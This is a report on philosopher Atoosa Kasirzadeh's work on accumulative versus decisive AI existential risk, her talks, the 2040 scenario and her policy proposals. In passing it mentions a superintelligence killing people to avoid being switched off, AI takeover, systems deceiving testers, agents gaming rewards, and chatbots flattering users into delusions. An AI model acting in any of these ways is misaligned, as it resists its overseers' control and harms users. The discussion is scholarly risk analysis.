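# Atoosa Kasirzadeh's interviews, talks and public commentary on AI risk

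## Who is Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and what is her accumulative view of AI risk?

Atoosa Kasirzadeh is a philosopher and AI researcher who works on the ethics, safety and governance of artificial intelligence. Much of her public commentary is about the idea that AI could permanently ruin civilisation without any single dramatic event, because ordinary harms such as disinformation, job losses and cyberattacks could build up, worsen one another and leave society too weak to survive a shock. She calls this accumulative risk and contrasts it with decisive risk, the more familiar worry about an abrupt, large-scale event, typically a takeover by a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human, or than humanity as a whole). She also speaks and writes about AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI, and about value alignment, the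 problem of making AI systems behave in line with human values.

### Career and ties to Google

Kasirzadeh came to philosophy from engineering. Her early profile at the Australian National University mentions studies in Switzerland, Sweden and Iran. She has two degrees in systems engineering and two doctorates: one in mathematics from the École Polytechnique de Montréal, where she specialised in operations research (the mathematics of planning and scheduling), and one in the philosophy of science and technology from the University of Toronto, which she finished in 2021. Her first papers are about airline crews, including the problem of rebuilding pilots' and copilots' schedules together. Some of that training carries over into her work on AI risk, which treats society as a network in which a fault in one place spreads to others.

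In March 2021 Kasirzadeh accepted a tenure-track post at the University of Edinburgh, where she later led research at the Centre for Technomoral Futures. She also led a research group at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and in 2023 held a British policy fellowship on the governance of generative AI. She moved from Edinburgh to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where, according to her website in late 2025, she is an assistant professor in the philosophy department and the software and societal systems department.

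Kasirzadeh has also worked for Google. She was a visiting research scientist at DeepMind in London in 2021 and later a visiting faculty member at Google Research. By late 2025 she was a part-time research scientist at Google DeepMind, a post also listed in *Atoosa Kasirzadeh*, a profile by Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy that funds her alignment research. Tech Policy Press' *Atoosa Kasirzadeh* instead lists her as a visiting researcher at Google, and her profile in the PhilPeople directory omits the words "part-time". These ties are relevant to her comments on regulating AI companies, although her best-known proposals would also affect Google. They include international monitoring of advanced AI development and strict protocols for the companies that do it.

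She is a member of the World Economic Forum's 2025 to 2027 council on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities comparable to human intelligence. The forum's *Network of Global Future Councils* lists the council's co-chairs as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Akiko Murakami, who heads Japan's AI safety institute. She has also co-chaired the programmes of the 2023 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, a main venue for research on bias and other present harms, and of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's 2025 and 2026 meetings, which draw a rather different crowd.

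### Two routes to an existential catastrophe

The full argument is in Kasirzadeh (2024), *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Kasirzadeh posted the paper online on 15 January 2024 and revised it twice, the second time a year later. The journal *Philosophical Studies* published it in 2025.

Kasirzadeh uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. This is broader than extinction risk, the possibility that AI kills everyone, because it includes a permanently ruined civilisation with survivors. The difference matters a good deal for her case. She doesn't use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wider definition, which covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth, because the debate about AI has mostly concerned humans.

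In this literature, "risk" can mean an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, or its probability multiplied by its severity. Kasirzadeh focuses mainly on causes. She asks by what route AI could cause a catastrophe, and she doesn't estimate how likely either route is.

The older literature focuses on superintelligence and relies on two claims that Bostrom developed. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent system need not be benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, are useful for very different final goals. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser combines the two. A superintelligence with the harmless-sounding goal of making as many paperclips as possible might, without malice, kill people so that they cannot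 turn it off, or use their bodies as raw material.

Kasirzadeh finds three assumptions behind stories of this kind. The first is that a single system causes the whole disturbance. The second is that modern infrastructure is so densely connected, and so open to that system, that it can affect everything from factories to energy grids. The third is that nothing limits the system's growing power. A shortage of prey eventually limits the number of predators, but in these stories an AI that acquires computing power gets better at acquiring more, while people lose their chance to intervene. The label "decisive" comes from Ord, who wrote that an existential catastrophe must be one decisive event and not a combination of events that is "bad in sum".

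Her accumulative hypothesis allows the combination that Ord rules out. It does not require superintelligence. The process starts with many AI systems and with harms that researchers already know well: manipulation, large-scale false content, cyberattacks, personal data leaks, discrimination, mass surveillance, job losses, and the energy used in training. These are usually called ethical or social risks and kept separate from existential risk, on the grounds that each has a limited reach and society can recover from it.

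But the harms interact, because the systems they affect depend on one another. Kasirzadeh focuses on economic, political and military systems. A government that expands AI surveillance provokes resistance, responds with more surveillance, and weakens its own democratic institutions in the process. Automation brings the largest gains to people who already have the means to adapt, which widens economic gaps. When one AI system works from another's faulty output, the error can grow as it spreads. Disruption spreads less evenly than in the decisive case, because a given AI system affects some clusters of institutions but not others. Disruptions from different clusters can still amplify one another where they meet.

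In the process, society loses resilience, its ability to absorb shocks and recover. Kasirzadeh draws the path as a zigzag, with local recoveries along a general trend towards fragility. At first, ordinary corrective forces contain a disturbance. Later, a new disturbance is more likely to reinforce existing problems.

Eventually the system reaches a threshold beyond which a small push, possibly from outside, has a very large effect, as when glass holds under rising pressure and then shatters. Failures then spread from one system to the next, reinforce each other, and end in an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares the build-up to greenhouse gases, where no single emission matters much but together they may change the climate irreversibly.

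She does not say where the threshold lies. She suggests that expert judgement, historical precedent and regular monitoring could help locate it, but leaves this to later work. This is a serious gap, because without some idea of the threshold it is hard to tell a society heading for permanent collapse from one that merely has many problems.

### The 2040 scenario

Kasirzadeh illustrates the mechanism with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

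The year is 2040. AI assistants help to run homes and cities, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data. Personalised propaganda has polluted public information so much that rational debate is nearly impossible, and forged messages imitate trusted sources well enough to spoil private communication too. Criminals first break into household devices to steal identities, and later networks of these devices are used to attack power grids and communications. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Surveillance has spread through both democracies and authoritarian states, and citizens censor themselves because someone might be watching.

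The scenario's economy is also in bad shape. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few of the promised new jobs have appeared, because AI systems even maintain themselves. Universal basic income has disappointed, partly because companies resisted the taxes that would have paid for it. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. An American-led bloc and one centered on China run separate technologies and financial systems, and smaller countries must join one or risk isolation. Kasirzadeh stipulates these figures to describe a world with very little capacity to absorb shocks, and does not present them as forecasts.

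Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity. Already unstable financial markets collapse, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people unwilling to trust one another or the authorities, which slows every attempt to restore order. Small faults in AI systems, tolerable in normal times, grow worse in the turmoil and spread into healthcare and communications. Governments are too busy with domestic problems to coordinate a response, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and recovery may no longer be possible.

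The scenario illustrates well how harms might interact, but it is less convincing as a test of the hypothesis. The trigger is a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, which would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so it is hard to judge how much of the collapse the earlier erosion explains. The last step is also the least developed. Kasirzadeh shows in some detail how things could get very bad, but says much less about why they would stay that way.

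She takes up a version of this worry herself, asking why another collapse of civilisation should count as existential when humanity survived earlier ones. She answers that no earlier civilisation was so tightly interconnected, and she cites COVID-19, a local outbreak that quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a modern shock can spread fast and far, but if anything it is evidence against permanent damage, because economies and supply chains largely recovered. The wars at the end of the 2040 story might cause permanent damage, but she does not develop them.

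Another objection is that nobody could track so many small, interacting effects, which would make the idea useless for assessing or reducing risk. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is real and that the paperclip story is elegant because it leaves that complexity out. She wants monitoring for early signs of instability, and computer simulations to test and refine the hypothesis. Until someone builds such models, her claim that the accumulative route is no less plausible than the decisive one means only that there is no good reason to rank them. It does not show that slow collapse is likely.

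Kasirzadeh cites earlier work that looked beyond sudden takeover, including Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's 2022 discussion of current and near-term AI as a possible contributor to existential risk. Her own contribution is a detailed contrast between the causes of sudden and accumulative risk, which other philosophers have found useful. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh draws on it heavily to argue that a model of AI risk by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne leaves out some ways an existential threat could arise.

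### Present harms and catastrophe

Kasirzadeh also wants the accumulative view to settle, or at least calm, a dispute between researchers who study AI's present harms and those who study catastrophe. The two groups have long treated their subjects as separate. She gives the example of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about existential risk. In a 2023 interview with CNN, he distinguished his concerns from those of Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on AI's ethical risks, and said he did not think hers were "existentially serious".

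She suggests two reasons for the split. The first is that work on catastrophe developed around models of a single agent pursuing a goal, while work on ethical risk covered many other kinds of AI system. The second is that leading writers on superintelligence often subscribe to effective altruism or to longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions), while many people who work on ethical risks find those philosophies objectionable or irrelevant.

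The accumulative view gives people who work on AI's social harms and people who fear catastrophe a reason to care about each other's work. If disinformation, surveillance and mass unemployment can compound into permanent collapse, then reducing them also reduces existential risk, and people who fear catastrophe cannot dismiss them as a distraction. Kasirzadeh concludes that AI safety research, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems, should give the compounding of social harms as much attention as the failures of a superintelligence. She proposes central control over the most advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

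How far this reconciles the two sides depends on what they disagreed about. Someone who opposes a discriminatory algorithm because it is unjust does not need to link it to the end of civilisation, and Kasirzadeh grants that not every social risk has such a link. Someone who expects a superintelligence soon will still want to deal with that first. But the two could work together on finding out which harms weaken which institutions, and how badly, because evidence can inform that question.

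### Her public record

Most of Kasirzadeh's known public commentary consists of lectures and panels, many of which are documented only by title on her own list. Between March 2022 and January 2023 she spoke on aligning language models with human values at Aarhus, Eindhoven, Stanford and elsewhere. For wider audiences, she joined a panel on AI ethics at Scotland's Festival of Politics in August 2023, gave a keynote on AI and the media for the International Press Institute that November, and sat on a panel in Exeter called "How safe is Artificial Intelligence?" in March 2024. She also appeared at the Sziget Festival in Hungary in 2023 and 2024. The Scottish AI Summit's page *Atoosa Kasirzadeh* lists two more sessions, one of them on the future of journalism. Recordings exist of a public discussion on law and AI, "Taming the terminator", and of an undated Edinburgh lecture in which she presented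 the accumulative argument.

Her broadcast appearances include two episodes of *Inside Story* on Al Jazeera English about regulating AI, both available to watch, and an ABC Radio interview, of which only a mention remains. She also spoke on a 2023 podcast about value alignment.

The written items are better preserved. They include an essay on ChatGPT for the philosophy site Daily Nous, an article on generative AI for the Royal Society of Edinburgh's magazine, a post on alignment for Google DeepMind's blog and a 2024 article for Tech Policy Press. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, an undated interview about alignment, survives in full. The Wall Street Journal featured her in a September 2023 story on AI's threat to humanity, The Times featured her in a story on whether language models are sentient, and Vox covered the accumulative paper. On 16 June 2025, Kasirzadeh (2025) announced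 the first essay of a Substack newsletter about "Human, life, AI, and future". She wrote that she had meant to start some months later with something very different, but that events had made waiting feel like avoidance.

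## How does she explain accumulative risk to general audiences?

The University of Edinburgh hosts a recording of a talk Kasirzadeh gave on the two types of risk while she was a Chancellor's Fellow there. In the talk's description, she first presents the abrupt AI catastrophe that dominates the debate, then contrasts it with the accumulative hypothesis, using her one everyday image, a boiling frog. She claims that the accumulative view can reconcile people who disagree about AI risk, and briefly mentions its implications for governance and long-term safety.

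The talk's description is not adapted for lay people. It opens with the same sentences as the abstract of Kasirzadeh's paper, and it calls the talk "this paper". It mentions "econopolitical structures" and "systems analysis" but gives no concrete examples, such as a power cut, a forged message or a lost job. It also omits the paper's 2040 scenario, which would give an audience something to picture, and her comparisons with greenhouse gases and glass under pressure. People deciding whether to watch get only the basic structure of the argument and the frog comparison.

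She begins more gently in a 2025 interview for Carnegie Mellon University's *Faculty Spotlight* than she did at Edinburgh, where she started with catastrophe. Asked about her work, she first talks about how people can "responsibly develop, deploy, and regulate AI systems to benefit society", and then names risk governance and value alignment as her two current subjects.

### The boiling frog

In the old story, a frog dropped into hot water jumps out, but a frog in slowly heating water stays until it is too late. (Real frogs jump out of slowly heating water too.) The image fits part of Kasirzadeh's argument well, because the danger rises in small steps and no single step seems worth reacting to. In some tellings, the frog is also too weak to jump by the time it notices the heat, which is a fair illustration of lost resilience.

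But the pot in the boiling frog analogy has only one source of heat, whereas Kasirzadeh describes many different harms that make each other worse. The analogy also lacks a trigger. The frog dies from more of the same heat, while a society on the accumulative path grows weaker and then meets a shock, without which it might survive for a long time.

The frog image could also mislead people about what goes unnoticed. Researchers study the harms on Kasirzadeh's list and newspapers report them constantly, so a listener might reasonably object that people have noticed them for years. People could still miss the combined effect on their institutions. The remedy differs too, because one thermometer would be enough to save the frog, while the sector monitors Kasirzadeh proposes would have to compare readings, since each sector can look tolerable on its own.

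Kasirzadeh supplies the parts that the frog analogy leaves out in the same sentence. She writes that the risks "slowly converge, undermining resilience until a triggering event results in irreversible collapse". Although most people will probably remember the frog instead, this is an accurate summary of her hypothesis.

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, illustrates the idea better with a financial crisis. Banks that depend on one another gradually become less resilient, nobody notices or corrects this, and then some event sets off a crisis through the weaknesses they share. No single powerful bank causes it by manipulating the world economy. The example includes the connections, slow weakening and trigger that accumulative risk involves, and many adults remember living through a financial crisis.

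### Coverage in the press

Kasirzadeh's website lists The Wall Street Journal, The Atlantic, TechCrunch and Vox among the outlets that have featured her work. It gives only the title of the Journal's story, "How worried should we be about AI's threat to humanity?", and none of her remarks. The story came out about four months before she posted the accumulative paper.

The website lists Vox's coverage beside the paper but does not name the article. It is probably Sigal Samuel's essay *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, a response to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Yudkowsky puts the odds at 99.5%. Soares puts them above 95% and objects to the word "risk", arguing that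 nobody in a car heading for a cliff talks about "gravity risk". They want all efforts to build superintelligence stopped, by bombing data centres if necessary.

Samuel contrasts them with a camp she calls "normalist", whose members expect AI to be a big deal like electricity and the internet, and expect society to adapt to it with safety research and the right regulation. She compares the two positions to the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck but never both at once. She calls them worldviews, each with its own assumptions, values and ways of reading evidence, and asks whether people might need a different story altogether. A colleague who worked on the essay with her wrote in the newsletter *the philosophy to shrimp pipeline* that the best way to look at AI's future "may be something else entirely".

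The accumulative view, as Kasirzadeh's paper states it, is one candidate for that third position. She agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that AI could end civilisation but disagrees about what this would take. If ordinary AI systems can do it by wearing down institutions, a ban on superintelligence would leave much of the danger in place. Kasirzadeh also gives no odds, which makes her case easier to defend but harder to summarise in a headline.

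She disagrees with the normalists about adaptation. Societies adapted to electricity through parliaments, courts, unions, schools and newspapers. If AI weakens institutions like these faster than they can respond, societies' past success at adapting is a poor guide to how they will cope with AI. A normalist could reply that earlier technologies also strained institutions, which changed and coped. Historical analogy won't settle this, and it would help more to know whether particular institutions are getting worse at noticing and correcting their mistakes.

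The two approaches can also lead to different interpretations of the same evidence. Samuel describes chatbots that have drawn people into delusions by supporting whatever they think, and that kept flattering users dangerously even after companies tried to stop it. For Yudkowsky and Soares, such cases show that developers cannot control what they make. On the accumulative view, the cases matter even if developers eventually fix the problem, because a few years of widespread manipulation could do lasting damage to public trust.

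### Could society recover?

A listener who accepts all this might still object that these harms are grave but not existential, since people have recovered from worse than mass unemployment, propaganda or even a failed power grid. The financial example makes this objection easy to raise, because the world economy was growing again by 2010. Kasirzadeh's direct reply, about interconnection, better explains how far a collapse could reach than why it would be permanent.

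Her point about resilience gives her a stronger answer. Whether a society recovers depends on its own condition as well as the size of the shock. A country with trusted officials, stocked warehouses and a working emergency service might get through a long blackout that would ruin a country without them. So she can accept that people could recover from each harm alone, and claim only that the harms together could destroy the means of recovery before the shock arrives.

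Her argument then depends on whether lost resilience can be rebuilt. Banks rebuilt their reserves after 2008, but with help from governments and central banks that were still functioning. A worldwide collapse might leave nobody able to help, and here interconnection does strengthen her case. Yet the uneven disruption she describes would spare some clusters of institutions, and recovery would begin there. Her argument therefore holds only if the final collapse is much more even than the damage that led up to it, which she has not shown.

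How long a collapse must last to count as permanent also matters. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use a time frame of a few thousand years in *AI Survival Stories*. They count three outcomes as existential: extinction, a population drastically reduced for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy in which AI systems are so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a mere loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Vredenburgh would add a world in which people survive with extremely low wellbeing, for example because AI systems have taken most of the resources.

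Few social collapses would last for thousands of years, but a loss of autonomy might. Something close to it could come about by the accumulative route if governments used AI to remove people's choices. Surveillance and propaganda can help sustain themselves, because people who are afraid to speak are unlikely to organise against them. A stable, unfree society would be a more convincing answer to the recovery objection than the wars that end Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario.

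### Vredenburgh and the survival stories

The most detailed use of the distinction by another philosopher is Vredenburgh's reply to Cappelen and colleagues, who start from a two-premise argument for doom. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. For humanity to survive, one of the premises must be false, and they describe four ways this could happen:

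- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau).
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so (a cultural plateau).
- Extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity (alignment).
- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that do want to destroy it (oversight).

Cappelen and colleagues treat these as four layers of protection, any one of which is enough to prevent doom. They estimate the probability of doom by multiplying each layer's chance of failing if the earlier ones have failed. If each chance were 50%, the probability of doom would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%.

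Vredenburgh objects that accumulative risk (which she also calls "aggregative") can remain even when a layer holds. If AI reaches a technical plateau, organisations could still build existing systems into politics, the economy and the military without proper safeguards, and so weaken all three. In the example with even chances, a technical plateau has a 50% chance, and the model counts every world with one as safe. If accumulative collapse had a 10% chance in those worlds, it would add five percentage points to the total risk, nearly doubling it. These figures are invented to illustrate how much the model could leave out.

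Cappelen and colleagues could defend their argument by pointing to their definition of "extremely powerful" systems as those with the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. If ordinary AI can do that by accumulation, it already counts as extremely powerful, and there has been no technical plateau. Their calculation still holds, but a technical plateau becomes much less likely, since progress would have to stop before AI could do this sort of damage, and it may already be too late for that. They also consider a threat without superintelligence, in which millions of human-level AIs control large parts of the economy and weapons systems. That is closer to Kasirzadeh's picture, but the danger still comes from strategic competition between humans and AIs, whereas her scenario doesn't require any AI system to compete with anyone.

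The distinction also matters for the cultural plateau. Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident could help bring about a ban. Vredenburgh finds this plausible for decisive risk but less so for some accumulative risks, again citing the banks. Over decades of deregulation, they held less and less cash, but until reserves fell to a tipping point, an overstretched bank could borrow from another. The system therefore absorbed small failures that might have served as warnings, and they did not lead to stricter rules.

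Vredenburgh therefore recommends testing the resilience of whole systems. Since the financial crisis, central banks have used stress tests to estimate whether banks could still meet their capital and liquidity requirements after a sudden shock. She thinks researchers still need to develop comparable methods for measuring society's vulnerability to AI. That will be difficult because there is no balance sheet for public trust, as there is for a bank.

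Waiting for an accident has problems even when the risk is decisive. Vredenburgh argues that a regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of a useful disaster would be treating the victims as a mere means to an end. If nobody intends the accident, it has to be bad enough to produce a ban but not so bad that it threatens humanity's survival, which is largely a matter of luck.

Her reply also shows that the line between the two types of risk is less clear than it first appears. Vredenburgh describes decisive risks as the work of agents who have central control over some means of destruction and use it intentionally, as in nuclear war. But the definition she quotes from Kasirzadeh is about abrupt, large-scale events and does not mention intention. A nuclear war caused by errors in several connected warning systems would be decisive by that definition because it is abrupt, even though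 nobody intended it.

The build-up to a sudden catastrophe can also be gradual. As Vredenburgh points out, each decision to develop a slightly more advanced AI system may add very little to the probability of extinction, while all the decisions together add a lot. This is a problem for the precautionary principle, which says, roughly, that decision-makers should avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. The principle will probably permit each new system considered alone, since the added risk is tiny and the benefits are significant, but it recommends caution when applied to the whole series. It doesn't settle which way to apply it, and the record on climate change makes Vredenburgh doubt that politicians will take the longer view. If she is right, the boiling frog, which Kasirzadeh uses to describe slow erosion, fits the approach to a dangerous superintelligence equally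 well.

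## What does she tell policy audiences about AI safety and regulation?

When she writes for policy readers, Kasirzadeh argues about what "AI safety" should cover and mostly leaves out slow collapse. Her main statement is *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), an opinion piece published on 22 May 2025 by Tech Policy Press, a website on technology and democracy. In it, she complains that for a decade congressional hearings, newspaper columns and technology entrepreneurs have treated AI safety as mainly about extinction risk.

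She thinks this sidelines the engineers who repair today's unreliable systems, suggests to the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations, and makes practical lawmakers wary of what sounds like science fiction. She wants policy to keep "low-probability catastrophes on the radar" while giving priority to dangers that people can already measure and reduce.

Her paper on accumulative risk doesn't estimate probabilities, but here she calls catastrophes improbable and predicts that AI will reshape infrastructure, jobs and public debate "long before it poses species-level dangers". Her order of priorities depends on both claims, but she doesn't argue for either. A reader who expects superintelligence in a few years will probably stop agreeing with her here.

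### The 383 papers

The article is based on a literature review by Kasirzadeh and the computer scientist Balint Gyevnar. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) examines which risks published AI safety research addresses and what remedies it offers. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of academic work, for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". Each paper also had to contain a word related to a stage of a system's life, such as "design", "train", "operate" or "delete".

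The search closed on 1 November 2023 and produced 2,666 papers. To catch influential work outside the journals, they also followed citations from 11 well-known papers, which added 117. They screened titles and abstracts, then full texts, and kept 383 papers after dropping those that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or applied only to one narrow use.

They then read each paper, added keywords to its authors' own, and used the keywords to sort the papers by method and by type of risk. These are the eight types, with the most common first:

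1. Noise and outliers: a model fails on mislabelled, corrupted or unusual data.
2. Lack of monitoring: nobody can tell what an opaque system is doing.
3. System misspecification: designers misunderstand what the system is for, or specify it badly.
4. Lack of control enforcement: a system's goals come apart from what people want.
5. Unsafe exploration: a learning agent does damage while trying things out.
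6. Adversarial attacks: somebody feeds the system inputs designed to fool it.
7. Non-stationary distributions: conditions change, and the system's training no longer fits them.
8. Undesirable behaviour: for example, an agent modifies itself or finds a way to collect its reward without doing the task.

The few papers that directly discuss existential risk are in the last and smallest group. Kasirzadeh adds in the article that the number of papers published each year has risen steadily since 2016 and that about two-thirds of the papers propose or test a concrete remedy.

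The review supports her point that published research looks very different from the public image of AI safety, but it can't show how large any of the risks is. Researchers may write many papers about noisy data because it is common and easy to experiment on, and few about a graver danger because there is nothing yet to test.

The search terms also affect the result. "Robust" is an everyday word in statistics and machine learning, so the search would have picked up many papers by people who would not call themselves AI safety researchers. The words for stages of a system's life did little to narrow the search, because they included "model", "data" and "system". The screening for a safety motive must have removed some of these papers, but it is not very surprising that noise and outliers came first. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their own labelling may be biased and suggest that the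 large number of papers keeps the effect small, but a large sample doesn't correct a mistake that the same people make every time.

The biggest limitation, which they acknowledge, is that apart from papers they found through citations, the sample omits preprints, much of the work of AI companies, and forums such as LessWrong, where people worried about extinction do much of their arguing. It also omits the three years of research since.

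Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh partly filled this gap in a follow-up, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). They added preprints and the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, which brought the AI safety sample to 1,780 papers up to July 2025, and compared these with 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. Robustness and adversarial attacks still feature heavily, but the follow-up describes AI safety as a mainly anticipatory field, concerned with risks from what AI systems can do, whereas the earlier review stressed immediate and practical problems. Some of the contrast Kasirzadeh drew for policy readers between sober research and apocalyptic talk probably came from leaving the laboratories out of the earlier review.

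### Lessons from aviation, medicines and nuclear power

Kasirzadeh sees AI as the latest in a line of dangerous technologies, the earlier of which people learned to manage. Aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity each developed its own safety science, but she finds the same principles in all of them. Engineers build in backups so one fault does not bring down the whole system. Operators monitor continuously so they can notice a deviation and recover from it. Technical standards go together with rules that change as evidence comes in.

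She therefore wants AI regulators to borrow from existing regimes, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft or the Food and Drug Administration's tracking of side effects once a medicine is on sale. The review similarly compares training an AI agent in simulation to using a flight simulator, and research on noisy data to reliability engineering.

Some safety engineers would reject that last comparison. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique from the system-safety tradition, argues that people mistake model reliability for safety, which has to be designed into whole systems. A model that reads blurred scans well can still harm patients if the hospital has dismissed the staff who used to catch its remaining errors. If the critique is right, the large number of papers on noisy data is weak evidence that AI researchers already practise safety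 in aviation's sense. The objection applies less to Kasirzadeh's own principles, which include monitoring and governance.

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) go further in *What Is AI Safety?*, although they do not discuss the review. They share Kasirzadeh's objection to defining the field by catastrophe. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, the text it learned from, so research that sorts harms by severity can miss their common cause. But they also object to treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, because this would exclude theoretical work on why an AI agent might seek power, and proposals such as licensing large models. They add that harms from autonomous AI agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering. They would count as AI safety any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Their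 definition would probably serve Kasirzadeh better than her own framing, since it is just as inclusive and doesn't depend on how similar AI is to an aeroplane.

Two differences between AI and industries with mature safety practices matter most. In those industries, the worst possible accident falls far short of human extinction, and the thing being assessed, such as an aircraft, cannot subvert the assessment. MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, raises both differences in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* to argue that AI companies fail to meet even those industries' standards. That argument is compatible with Kasirzadeh's view that the standards are a sensible minimum.

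According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the safety practices emerging around the most capable models often fit badly with established risk management and may even undermine it. Regulators may therefore have to adapt rules written for aircraft or medicines before they are of much use for AI.

### What governments would gain and what they should do

Kasirzadeh claims five advantages for her approach. Lawmakers could target specific, observable failures without taking a position on superintelligence. Coalitions would be easier to build, because the approach would recognise the knowledge of experts in security, ethics and engineering. Oversight could adapt faster, with tools like the ones regulators use for medical devices. Companies would have to meet measurable standards and could no longer rely on speculative pledges to prevent doomsday. People who disagree about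 the odds of extinction could still agree that financial models should resist manipulation and self-driving cars should obey speed limits.

The last of these is the most persuasive, because laws often depend on people agreeing on a rule while disagreeing about the reasons for it. The claim about coalitions is weaker. In their follow-up, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the concerns of both, then checked a subset of the scores themselves. Only 59 papers did both to a substantial degree. None of the 59 dealt with robustness to errors and attacks, a topic that about a fifth of the papers in the low-scoring majority addressed. Work that connects ethics and safety more often concerns whose values a system should follow. Engineering may offer an opportunity for cooperation, but it has not yet brought the two fields together.

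She ends with four proposals:

- **Baseline safeguards.** The law would require tests against deliberate attacks, published descriptions of models, and secure handling of data for any AI system used where safety or rights are at stake.
- **Incident reporting.** A confidential database would collect near misses, as aviation's does, with shared categories for analysing their causes.
- **"Safety science courts".** Interdisciplinary bodies would audit models, try to replicate developers' claims and publish warnings, much as drug-safety committees do.
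- **Open-source oversight tools.** Public investment would give small developers and regulators affordable ways to examine a model's inner workings, simulate attacks on it and monitor it after release.

The courts are the most original of the four and the least developed. They would need access to models that companies guard closely, and Kasirzadeh does not say whether the courts could demand it or what would happen if a developer ignored a warning.

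The law already requires some incident reporting. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models classed as posing systemic risk must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a limit of 72 hours. These laws mainly cover serious incidents at a few developers. The aviation model Kasirzadeh has in mind also depends on pilots and controllers reporting near misses in confidence.

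### Two objections

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that fixes for present systems will not scale to superintelligence by arguing that safety engineering has always been incremental. Early aircraft inspections grew into today's strict airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. She says standards for AI could develop the same way, even though AI poses "fundamentally different challenges".

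This works for failures that people survive, notice and have time to study. Aviation improved because investigators could examine one crash before the next generation of aircraft flew. A takeover by a superintelligence would leave nobody to investigate, and a system able to deceive its testers would make the evidence unreliable well before that. Her own accumulative hypothesis raises another problem, because institutions that AI has weakened would be worse at learning from failures. Near-miss reporting might reveal this weakening early, but only if somebody compared the reports across sectors, which her article doesn't ask for.

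The other objection is that talk of extinction usefully attracts attention and money. Kasirzadeh accepts that this focus has value, but thinks it becomes counterproductive when it crowds out other research or erodes public trust. She adds that visible short-term successes would help justify long-term spending on existential risk.

That last point is sensible, but she offers no evidence of crowding out, and her review suggests the opposite. If publications have risen every year and only a tiny share are about extinction, talk of extinction has hardly held back other safety research. It may have drawn away political attention or funding, which a count of papers does not measure.

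The evidence is better in Europe, where a focus on catastrophe does seem to have pushed a present harm to the margin. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) point out in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the 2025 code of practice for companies under the AI Act specifies four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Large-scale discrimination is not on the list, although companies may still have to consider it under a more general category. But the code also counts against Kasirzadeh's worry that talk of catastrophe makes lawmakers wary, because European officials evidently took such talk seriously enough to write it into their guidance.

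### Where the accumulative argument went

The article never mentions accumulative risk, although elsewhere Kasirzadeh uses the accumulative view to connect present harms with catastrophe. She says only that existential risk is a legitimate topic which she has "addressed in other work", and that extinction by a superintelligence is one conception of it. Leaving out the accumulative view makes the article easier for sceptics to accept. It also means that she argues for dealing with present harms on the grounds that they are real and measurable, without suggesting that together they could be existential.

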